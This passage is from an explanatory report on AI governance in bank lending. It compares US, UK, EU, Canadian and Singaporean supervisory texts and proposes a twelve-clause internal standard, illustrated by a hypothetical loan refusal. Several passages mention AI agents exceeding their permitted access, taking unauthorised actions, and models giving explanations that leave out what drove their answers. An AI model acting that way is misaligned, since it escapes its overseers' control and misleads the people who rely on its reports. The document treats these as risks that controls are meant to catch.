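Lawyers disagree about how demanding the proposed third-party risk management guidance is. National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose More Prescriptive Third-Party Risk Management Framework* points to specific elements that banks should address in board-approved policies. However, the proposal, as quoted in National Law Review's *New Proposed Risk Management Guidance*, "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", which supports the less demanding reading. The agencies could still act against violations of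 law and unsafe practices. The comment period now runs until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and the 2023 guidance applies until the agencies adopt a final version.

Three of the agencies also issued a statement on core providers, the companies that run many small banks' account systems. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports the regulators' complaint that these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their checks. The agencies will consider transparency and contract terms when they decide how closely to supervise a core provider. This could help small banks that get their AI tools from one.

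The proposal also lets banks have consortia and certification bodies do part of their checking. Several small banks could share a validator and a set of difficult files that none could afford alone. But a certificate for the memo tool wouldn't cover the word "cautious" in one bank's instructions or the policies in its document collection, so each bank would still have to run the tool on its own files.

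## What supervisors and the law ask for

The law requires few of the controls that would let a bank trace its decision to refuse the joinery. In the United States, supervisors have replaced detailed guidance on models with looser guidance that leaves out language models and agents. The EU requires logs and human oversight for systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but banks have until 2 December 2027 to comply.

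### The US guidance on models

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks were expected to review each model at least once a year, get evidence from vendors of how they developed their models, and have the board or its delegates approve model policies annually. The guidance also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their work. SR 11-7 was formally non-binding, but its frequent references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it.

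On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps the idea of effective challenge but sets no interval for validation. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

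A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them under its general risk management. If the joinery's bank were a large American one, the guidance would cover its scoring model but not its memo tool. The agencies also exclude fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so the guidance might not cover the rule that sends a firm with a 6% chance of default to an officer.

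The exclusion may have changed less than it seems. As Sullivan & Cromwell point out, SR 11-7 defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates. A default probability fits that definition much better than a two-page memo, so a bank could already have argued that its memo tool was outside the guidance.

SR 26-2 recognises that a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misuse it. The bank would run this risk if it began automatically refusing every firm with a 6% score after testing the score only as an aid to officers.

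In OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), the agencies announced that they would ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC repeated the plan in a risk report a few weeks later, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In the risk report, the OCC also noted that banks might start using these systems more for "material financial decisions", while methods for validating them were still evolving. By early December 2026 the agencies had apparently not issued the request.

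In a separate request about its technology examinations, the FDIC asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of new technology from controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The request is mainly about security and technology risk, so the answers are unlikely to settle what a bank should record about a loan decision.

### The OCC's risk tiers

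On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate generative and agentic AI. It uses the term "super intelligence" to mean AI. The term comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, as PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) explains. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person edited and approved it.

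Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may still refer to it during an examination, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026).

The OCC's main principle is that controls should depend on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for assigning a use to a risk tier: the consequences of the decision, whether it can be reversed, its impact on customers or finances, the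 system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance (where the system comes from).

According to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), an AI output is explainable if someone can trace it to a rationale good enough to meet legal duties, such as giving a refused applicant reasons.

Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out the four tiers, which this table shortens:

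| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with some or full autonomy; high impact; hard or impossible to reverse | Payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly or carries high weight in a decision; a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting; messages to customers that an agent initiates; decisions on money-laundering alerts |
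| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; research |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools; general questions from staff |

The memo tool in the joinery's case could belong in tier 2 or tier 3. It summarises documents for a credit memo that an officer has to approve, which suggests tier 3. But it also recommends refusing the loan, which looks more like AI-assisted underwriting and so suggests tier 2. Tier 2 also seems to fit because the files contain bank statements and the joinery could lose the clinic contract before anyone reversed a wrong refusal.

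The tool's tier depends largely on how much the memo influences officers, which the bank can't tell from the tool's stated purpose. If withholding the recommendation in a trial lowered refusals by 20 percentage points, tier 3 would be hard to defend. The OCC prescribes no scoring formula, so two banks with the same tool could reasonably assign it different tiers, at least until one of them measures its influence.

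### Oversight, records and challenge under the framework

The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves each output before the bank uses it. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and can step in. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that reviewers may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change or stop an action. Large numbers of approvals can undermine this oversight. Crowell & Moring quote the OCC's phrase "a nominal click" for approval without meaningful review.

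Crowell & Moring suggest that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight works. An examiner would learn more, though, from how many deliberately planted errors reviewers catch than from how often they override the AI.

The National Law Review advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct material outputs and actions, including inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and changes to the system. This list covers much of the joinery's decision record, but not what the officer saw on screen.

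Under the framework, examiners may also find a control failure when a system acts outside its approved purpose, even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose an agent with permission to check the joinery's credit record also looks up the owner's brother. The loan decision may be sound, but the agent had no authority for the second search. To detect this, the bank needs a written list of permitted actions to compare with the log. The National Law Review recommends stating a system's limits in terms the bank can test.

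The OCC also deals with what should happen after a system has gone wrong. According to The Legal 500, the bank may need to find every affected customer, assess the harm to each and have someone independent check that this work is complete. This takes better records than explaining one refusal does. If the memo tool has treated one-off costs as permanent, the bank has to search all its old files for firms with such costs, and it can't do that if it stored the memos as scanned images with no common case number.

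The OCC suggests more frequent or deeper independent challenge when a system is consequential, highly autonomous or fast-changing. Steptoe adds that validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or its supplier keeps updating it, which fits the evidence on language models well.

However, Morrison Foerster report that banks may adapt the independence, scope and frequency of this work to factors such as how fast the system changes and how far it relies on outside suppliers. This may be a weakness, because a bank could use it to justify letting the tool's builders do most of the testing, on the grounds that they can keep up with monthly updates. The examiner would then have to judge whether the testing still counted as independent challenge.

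### What US examiners ask, and what they can enforce

Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story of 13 October, reports that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC have been questioning banks about AI agents. According to two unnamed sources, the regulators ask what limits banks place on the agents, how banks monitor and approve their actions, and whether a bank can clearly track and audit an agent's decisions. They also ask whether people remain involved in key decisions and how the bank would shut an agent down.

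The inquiries centre on uses such as cybersecurity, so examiners may not have asked the same questions about credit memos. They include smaller banks, presumably some below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that similar discussions were under way in June. In October the regulators were still gathering information rather than telling banks what to do.

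An examiner who gets poor answers has limited options. The usual formal tool is a "matter requiring attention", which identifies a problem that the bank has to correct. Under OCC and FDIC standards in force since 2 November 2026, issuing one requires either an actual violation of a banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. Crowell & Moring conclude that departing from the AI framework isn't enough by itself to justify one.

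These standards seem poorly suited to the joinery's case, because customers bear most of the harm from a wrong refusal and one of the two grounds for a finding concerns only the bank's finances. A tool that wrongly refuses good firms costs the bank some interest, but probably not enough to count as a material financial risk. The examiner would then have to find a violation of law, such as giving applicants inaccurate reasons.

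State-chartered banks also answer to state supervisors. According to Steptoe, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released its own risk-based AI framework for state examiners in September 2026.

### The United Kingdom and the euro area

The UK's main text is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The PRA published it in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes policy statement PS6/23* (2023) lists the statement's five principles, which cover identifying models and classifying their risk, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk.

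The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) is much broader than SR 26-2. It applies to all models that inform business decisions, whatever technology they use, including models from vendors. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative output, so it could cover the joinery's memo. The PRA also asks firms to consider extending their controls to important fixed rules, such as the one that sends the joinery's application to an officer.

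SS1/23 applies to fewer banks, however. The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023) limits it to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, which excludes many smaller lenders. The PRA amended SS1/23 in April 2026. Under a related change, described in the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), these firms now also assess their stress-test models against SS1/23.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that SS1/23 predates the wide use of generative AI and doesn't explicitly address all its risks. Under SS1/23, for example, documentation should be detailed enough for an outside expert to understand a model and reproduce its results. A bank can meet that standard with a scorecard, but a rented language model may give a different answer to the same input the next day. Addleshaw Goddard also says that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans to publish examples of good and poor practice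 instead of new rules.

In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) has raised explainability and challenge with banks, including in a speech on 24 February 2026. The speech is not binding, but under EU law the ECB can order a bank it supervises to strengthen weak controls. The ECB's guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, has a section on machine learning, but the guide covers models for calculating capital, not tools that draft memos.

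The ECB's most concrete recent demand was for plans against cyberattacks that use AI. In July it gave banks until the end of October 2026 to produce them, according to Khaleej Times. One source said that supervisors were also asking euro-area banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI. A bank needs such a map before it can trace AI reasoning, but the map doesn't show what happened in any one decision.

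### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. The duties for these high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank may be both without intending to. A bank that rents a general-purpose language model and instructs it to assess people's creditworthiness may turn a system that wasn't high-risk into one that is, and the Act then treats the bank as the provider.

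A provider must build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life and people can oversee it properly. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. This is one of the few legal texts that name automation bias.

A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell individuals that it uses the system to make or support decisions about them. Before first using a credit-scoring system, it must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and set out how human oversight will work and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. Providers and deployers that breach these duties face fines of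 up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act's duties are strong on human oversight but weaker on challenge. The provider of a credit-scoring system checks that it meets the requirements before putting it into use, and the Act doesn't require an outside assessor. Financial law already requires EU banks to have independent risk functions, so someone who didn't build the system may well test it, but the AI Act adds little to that.

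The logs are also only required to cover events in the system, so they could record that the memo was produced without showing whether the officer read it. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) warns that organisations may meet recordkeeping duties with documents that can't be used to answer questions about a single case. It proposes that organisations should be able to reconstruct one real decision from their records, within a time that depends on the risk and in a form that an independent reviewer can follow.

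### Canada, Singapore and the Financial Stability Board

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, with no exception for generative AI. Banks will have to keep an inventory of their models and rate the risk of each one. They will also have to document each model throughout its life and have people independent of its developers review it.

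The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The proposal explicitly covers generative AI and agents, and would give firms 12 months to adjust after the guidelines are final. Firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it. How far a bank relies on an AI is close to how much the AI influences its decisions, so a trial that withholds the AI's recommendation could help the bank justify its rating.

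The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 and other countries, has consulted on sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. It can't impose rules on banks, but national supervisors often draw on its work. In a comment to the FSB, the software company 11/11 AI quotes the consultation report's warning that agents can take "illegal, unethical, or unauthorised actions". The company argues that an agent with access to a payment system can immediately use all of that access unless an independent control checks each action first.

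In another comment, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposes a written conclusion for every high-risk use. The conclusion would name the system, its permitted operating conditions, the tests, the remaining risks, the person accountable and the changes that would require a new assessment. Functionally independent staff would carry out the review, and outside assessors would be used where the bank lacks the skill or independence. The company insures AI systems, so it would gain from more outside assessment, but the proposed contents are sensible and resemble the challenger's record for the memo tool.

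Certavixx Technologies, which also has products to sell, warns that effective challenge is lost when one AI monitors another and both depend on the same models or data. Experiments in which language models chose the same wrong answers support this. The warning is also relevant to the OCC's framework, whose testing methods include using language models as judges.

The table compares six of these texts. Singapore's row describes the proposal.

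| Text | Legal force | Generative AI | Records | Human review | Independent challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | None of its own | Excluded | Model inventory and adequate documentation | Users should understand a model's limits | Experts with independence and enough standing to force changes |
| OCC framework (US) | None; a resource for examiners | Main subject | Enough to reconstruct material outputs and actions | Reviewers with expertise, information, capacity and authority | More for consequential, autonomous or fast-changing systems |
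| SS1/23 (UK) | Supervisory expectation for some banks | Covered, but not specifically addressed | Enough for an outside expert to reproduce a model's results | Focuses on models, not single outputs | Independent validation |
| EU AI Act | Law, with fines; from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | Covered if it assesses individuals' creditworthiness | Automatic event logs | Trained overseers who can override and stop the system | Provider assesses its own system |
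| E-23 (Canada) | Supervisory guideline; from 1 May 2027 | Covered | Model inventory and documentation throughout a model's life | Focuses on models, not single outputs | Independent model review |
| AI risk guidelines (Singapore) | Guidelines; failure to follow them can count against a firm in supervision | Covered | Inventory and documentation of AI uses | Human oversight in proportion to risk | Testing in proportion to risk |

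None of the six requires a bank to measure how often AI output changes its decisions. A bank could meet all six and still be unable to tell whether the memo affected its decision in the joinery's case.

### Whether guidance should bind

The main argument for non-binding guidance is that binding rules about AI go out of date. SR 11-7 lasted 15 years, but the four releases of one language model that Han compared came out within about six months. If supervisors had required banks to set a model's temperature to zero, banks couldn't have applied the rule to Claude Opus 5, which doesn't accept a temperature setting. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece, suggests that this is why the agencies left generative AI out of SR 26-2. The piece also credits the agencies with recognising that a bank can suffer from failing to use models as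 well as from using bad ones.

Sullivan & Cromwell expect the new guidance to reduce the burden of compliance, which matters most to banks with small risk teams. The OCC is also reviewing its rules so that all its banks, not only a few, can use AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

Critics think supervisors have given up too much. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the agencies to scrap the policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, citing growing risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). She is mainly concerned about cyberattacks, but the same policies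 apply to an examiner who finds that a bank can't reconstruct its loan decisions.

Non-binding guidance can also leave a careful bank unsure what is enough. The OCC tells banks they needn't assess themselves against its framework, but law firms advise them to study it because examiners may use it. A bank that builds full decision records pays for them now, while a competitor that keeps none may never face a finding for it.

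The critics are right about enforcement, at least for wrongly refused applications. An examiner who can issue a formal finding only for a legal violation or a material financial risk can do little about a tool that mostly harms applicants. But the EU had to postpone its detailed duties before they applied to credit scoring, which gives some support to the case for flexibility.

A binding rule could adopt The Regulatory Review's test and give a bank a set number of days to reconstruct a decision that the examiner picks. It wouldn't have to prescribe the technology, so the bank could use a scorecard, a language model or an agent, and could change its logging software without asking permission. Small banks would need more time or help from their suppliers, and the rule would have to define which decisions are serious enough to count. The rule would test only the records, so a bank could pass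 with accurate records showing that an officer had approved the decision to refuse the joinery without opening the accounts.

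## What an internal standard would contain

Supervisors leave most controls on AI reasoning to the bank, so a bank that wants to trace its decisions has to write its own standard. Twelve clauses would cover the joinery's loan and most other uses of AI. A few restate legal duties, and some follow from experiments on reviewers or language models. The rest are judgement calls that another sensible bank could write differently.

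If the joinery is a company in the EU, the AI Act and the GDPR would barely apply to its loan, so the bank would be adopting nearly all of the standard by choice.

### The twelve clauses

The standard should cover any AI whose output feeds into a decision, including tools that only summarise documents or put cases in order. The US definition of a model is too narrow to copy because, as Sullivan & Cromwell note, it excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) recommends a central inventory. The inventory should have one entry per use rather than per product, because the same language model may write both credit memos and meeting notes. The risk function should check software updates and invoices as well as asking each department to report its tools, because a supplier can add AI features to an old product without the bank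 noticing the new risks, as PYMNTS points out.

The risk tier depends on the consequences of failure, as in the OCC's framework. That framework assigns no fixed controls to its tiers, according to The National Law Review, so the bank has to set its own. Broad classes can also hide large differences. In the early 2000s, for example, the market and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low risk, from company bonds to complex mortgage-backed securities (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). The inventory should therefore keep the facts behind each tier, including any measured influence. The FSB, which published its final report on AI on 15 October 2026, recommends assessing each use "at inception and thereafter", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

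The standard would define permitted use through limits that software can check, such as loan size, type of firm and which data the tool may open. It would also list cases in which the tool must give no recommendation. For agents, the bank may have to forbid some actions outright. ABC Color's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos* (2026) reports that the FSB advises this.

The minimum decision record contains the 12 fields in the joinery's record. For agents, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company would add the system's identities, permissions and memory, and how one agent passed a task to another. Retention periods are based partly on law. The requirement to record what the officer saw is based on judgement, but without that record the bank can't investigate its own review.

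The clause on reasons admits four kinds, each with its own test:

| Kind of reason | Test it must pass |
|---|---|
| Variable in a scoring model | The bank gets the same contribution when it recalculates with the reference group it chose in advance |
| Reason in a language model's memo | A document supports it, and the recommendation changes when the bank changes that fact |
| Lending rule | The version in force that day gives the same result |
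| Officer's own judgement | A note from before the decision names the document and page |

Under the standard, a language model's later explanation of why it recommended refusal would not be accepted as evidence. US law requires lenders to give accurate reasons. The test for language models is based on experiments in which models explained their answers without mentioning what had changed them.

The case for review before use rests on law for high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027, and otherwise on experiments and judgement. According to ABC Color, the FSB wants reviewers to have the ability, authority and incentives to intervene. Incentives are the easiest to forget, but an officer judged on the number of files completed has a reason not to check the accounts.

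The standard would require the bank to challenge the AI's reasoning before launch and after every change to the model, instructions or sources. Experiments support repeating the challenge after changes, since some verdicts changed with new model versions. Who does this work and how often are matters of judgement.

An officer who disagrees with a memo should have to write only one line, and the business owner should have ten working days to reply. Some cases should go to a more senior person automatically. The FSB recommends that banks define the conditions that trigger human approval, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). For the memo tool, one condition could be a difference between the profit figure in the memo and the officer's own.

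Every exception needs an expiry date, because a temporary waiver without one can last for years. Ninety days with one renewal is a reasonable initial limit.

Each use also needs one named owner. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for every AI agent in its critical processes without making a phone call. The owner can't be the AI system itself. The FSB's draft report suggested treating AI as "synthetic employees", but the final report drops this and warns that agents don't reason like humans.

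The standard's provisions for monitoring AI systems and suspending their use would rest partly on the EU AI Act, which will require organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and to suspend use if they have reason to think a system presents a risk. Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that US examiners now ask about shutting down AI systems as part of routine examinations.

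The table sets out the evidence for each clause. "Part law" means that a legal duty covers some uses at some banks.

| Clause | Basis | Evidence required | Who produces it | Who checks it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and inventory | Judgement | An entry for each use | Business owner | Risk function | The use stops until someone registers it |
| Risk tier | Judgement, part law | Facts behind the tier, including influence | Business owner | Challenger | The strictest tier applies |
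| Permitted use | Judgement, part law | List of permitted loans, data and actions | Business owner | Challenger | The tool may not run |
| Decision record | Part law, part judgement | The 12 fields, with a hash held outside the bank | Software and officer | Internal audit | An officer decides again without the tool |
| Reasons | Part law, part experiments | A source and test result for each main reason | Software | Risk function | The officer writes reasons from the documents |
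| Review before use | Part law, part experiments | Officer's notes; catch rate for seeded errors | Officer; risk function | Internal audit | The decision doesn't leave the bank |
| Challenge | Experiments and judgement | Tests, findings and replies | Challenger | Internal audit | No launch, or a return to the old version |
| Disagreement and escalation | Judgement | Override, reason and reply | Officer and business owner | Risk function | The case goes to the chief risk officer |
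| Exceptions | Judgement | Reason, signature, substitute check and end date | Person who wants the exception | Challenger | The normal clause applies |
| Monitoring | Part law, part judgement | Monthly errors, verdicts and complaints | Business owner | Risk function | Suspension after two missed months |
| Named owner | Judgement | A name and a deputy | Head of department | Internal audit | Suspension until someone accepts |
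| Power to suspend | Part law, part judgement | Results of two shutdown drills a year | Owner and IT staff | Internal audit | No launch |

### Wording that a test can fail

arc42, a software-architecture project, publishes a sample requirement for a lending system that shows how to make such clauses measurable. The explanation must list the top three factors in at most 150 words. Every factor must trace back to data on record at the time of the decision. If one doesn't, the system may not decide, and the application goes to a person. Each month, auditors examine at least 500 decisions, of which 98% must have explanations that are clear and fully supported. None may have an unsupported critical reason for refusal.

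A bank can tell whether it has met these conditions, which is harder with a phrase like "appropriate explanations". But even if a sample of 500 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The joinery's memo would also pass the check on sources, because the 14,000 euros is in the accounts, so the wording for the memo tool has to go further.

> Every reason for refusal in a memo must cite a page in the decision record. The software changes the fact behind the main reason to a value fixed in advance (if the fact is profit, the previous year's figure), reruns the tool five times and stores the results. If the recommendation changes in fewer than four runs, the officer must instead give reasons based on the documents.

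The officer has more work to do after a failed test, but the failure doesn't mean the memo is wrong, because another reason may also have been enough for a refusal.

> Before refusing a loan above 25,000 euros, the officer opens the firm's accounts, writes down its normal profit and the page that supports it, and confirms that the memo deals with every document in the file. Each quarter, the risk function plants 50 wrong figures and 50 omissions in memos on copies of closed files. If reviewers catch fewer than 35 of either kind, a second officer reviews every refusal until the reviewers pass a later test.

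A team that catches 80% of omissions on average would score below 35 by chance about 3% of the time. A team that catches only 60% would pass about 10% of the time. To reduce both kinds of mistake, a bank has to plant more errors.

> Either the business owner or the head of validation can suspend the tool alone. They must do so within four working hours if it makes serious errors on more than 8 of the 200 standing test files, if more than 1 in 100 sampled decision records is missing a field, or if the supplier changes the model without notice. The tool restarts only after the head of validation has signed a retest.

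The numbers in all three clauses are matters of judgement. The bank should write down why it chose them, so that someone can argue for better ones later.

### The joinery's loan when review works

In the first run, the memo treats 14,000 euros as the joinery's normal profit and recommends refusal. The inventory lists the memo tool as a high-tier use because its recommendations raised refusals by 20 percentage points in a trial at launch. The loan is within the limit of 250,000 euros.

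The test of reasons doesn't catch the mistake. When the software replaces 14,000 euros with the previous year's 62,000, all five runs recommend approval, so the memo correctly identifies the low profit as what drove the recommendation, even though the reason itself is wrong.

The officer catches the mistake while looking for a page that supports the normal profit. The note on the workshop move is two pages after the profit figure. The officer adds the cost back, writes one line of disagreement and approves the loan. The bank asks officers for normal profit because the challenge before launch found that the tool misread one-off costs.

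The disagreement goes to the named owner. It is the third that month about one-off costs, so the bank's monitoring rules require a search of earlier refusals. The owner can search them because every memo has a case number and the record of each calculation contains its inputs. If the owner then changes the tool's instructions, the challenger has to test the tool again.

Nobody knows why the model used the wrong figure even though it had the note and the bank's policy on one-off costs. The bank also can't tell whether this officer would have found the note if the officer hadn't had to write down a page number. The loan may still default, since the scoring model's estimate of that risk is still 6%.

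### When the same mistake gets through

In the second run, the lending team is short of staff. The head of lending has obtained a 60-day exception from the requirement to open the accounts and write down the normal profit. As a substitute check, a second officer reviews one refusal in five. On day 50, the officer handling the joinery's application has the memo open for four minutes, doesn't open the accounts, and refuses the loan for insufficient repayment capacity. This refusal isn't one of those the second officer reviews.

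Four months later, the joinery's owner complains, arguing that the move was a one-off cost. The standard gives the risk function ten working days to reconstruct the decision, and requires the work to be done by someone who had no part in the original decision.

That person first compares the record's hashes with the external auditor's copy and finds no changes. The record shows that the model had the note and the policy on one-off costs but still entered 14,000 euros into the calculator. The supplier has since retired that version of the model, so the bank can't run it again and instead uses the five reruns the software stored on the day of the refusal. With 62,000 euros, the tool recommended approval every time.

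The record of what the officer saw shows that nobody opened the accounts. The officer was allowed to leave them unopened under the exception, which names the people who proposed and accepted the risk. Without the exception, the officer would probably have taken the blame for a decision made higher up.

It is harder to tell whether the memo changed the outcome. The invented trial showed that the recommendation was very probably decisive for firms with no missed payments, such as the joinery. But this result describes a group of firms, and officers had more time during the trial.

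The bank can now tell the applicant that its memo treated a one-off cost as permanent and that nobody checked this. A different officer decides the application again without the memo. The risk function also reruns the 200 test files and finds serious errors in six. That is below the limit of eight, so the bank doesn't have to suspend the tool, although the tool's business owner still may.

The reconstruction can't show what the officer thought during those four minutes, or whether the joinery would have repaid the loan. If the joinery lost the clinic contract in the meantime, a new decision won't bring it back.

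### A light tier and a strict one

An internal drafting aid needs only a few of these controls. The bank registers it, names an owner, bars it from customer data and reviews 20 outputs a quarter. The bank keeps metadata instead of full text and doesn't test the reasons the tool gives. The main risk is that someone pastes the tool's text into a credit file, which counts as a different use in a higher tier.

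Instant credit decisions need nearly everything in the standard, but officers can't review each one before it is made. The bank has to compensate with stricter limits on the system's use, such as capping the loan amount, referring applications with missing data to staff, and stopping automatically if the approval rate moves too far in a day. Staff check a sample of decisions afterwards and review refusals when applicants ask.

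The next table estimates the extra staff hours in the first year, with the memo tool for comparison. All figures are assumptions.

| Work | Drafting aid, 200 users | Memo tool, 12,000 files | Instant decisions, 60,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering the use and setting limits | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Challenge before launch | 8 | 800 | 800 |
| Tests after changes | 4 | 240 | 240 |
| Review before use | 0 | 2,200 | 0 |
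| Seeded errors, or samples afterwards | 8 | 270 | 1,000 |
| Disputes and reconstruction drills | 0 | 100 | 550 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| **Total hours** | **24** | **4,050** | **3,030** |

The estimate of 800 hours of challenge is based on two lenders each spending 45 minutes per file on 400 files, plus 200 hours of analysis. Review of the memo tool adds ten minutes per file, and one file in ten gets a second reader. For instant decisions, staff check 500 cases a month at ten minutes each, and 900 refused applicants a year ask for a person, who spends half an hour on each case.

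If each person works 1,600 hours a year, meeting the standard takes about two and a half extra people for the memo tool and about two for instant decisions. For the memo tool, that is 20 minutes per file in the first year, four fifths of the 25 minutes the head of lending had claimed the tool saves. From the second year the work takes about 16 minutes per file, because the launch work is done.

Smaller banks would spend much more time per file. More than 1,800 of the memo tool's hours don't depend on the number of files, so a bank with 1,200 files a year would spend over 100 minutes on each. It would have to share test files with other banks, plant fewer errors and accept less certain results, or decide that the tool isn't worth having.

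### Published control sets

A bank can start from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that the framework is voluntary and applies across industries. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. This is a useful order for thinking about a tool, but the framework doesn't set criteria for whether a credit memo passes.

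ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes a management system for AI, including policies, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside body can certify an organisation against it, which may help a bank choose a supplier. But the certificate covers how the supplier manages its AI, and is little evidence of whether that AI misreads one-off costs when it writes memos.

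The third set is specific to finance. In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's framework to the sector. The Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes it as scalable to institutions of different size and complexity. Braswell (2026) says in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* that it isn't mandatory.

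The Cyber Risk Institute's FS AI RMF contains 230 control objectives, with 81 under govern, 47 under map, 59 under measure and 43 under manage, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). A companion guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective. KPMG contributed to the framework and sells services for applying it. The framework cites the 2011 model-risk guidance, which US agencies replaced two months after the framework's release.

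A questionnaire places the bank in one of four stages of AI adoption, with 21 objectives applying at the lowest stage and all 230 at the highest. The bank rates itself, and FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* (2026) warns that the answers are subjective and that a low rating removes controls. The stage also describes the whole bank, although the danger usually comes from a single use of AI. One question is whether AI drives outcomes, and a bank that has never measured the memo's influence can only guess at the answer.

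The financial-sector framework is probably the best of the three for finding gaps, especially in privacy, security and supplier management, which the twelve clauses barely touch. But it can't replace the clauses, because a bank can satisfy some of its controls with a document, regardless of what its officers do with the memos. Sample control Govern 1.2.3, for example, is to develop an acceptable use policy for AI.

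### Paper instead of better decisions

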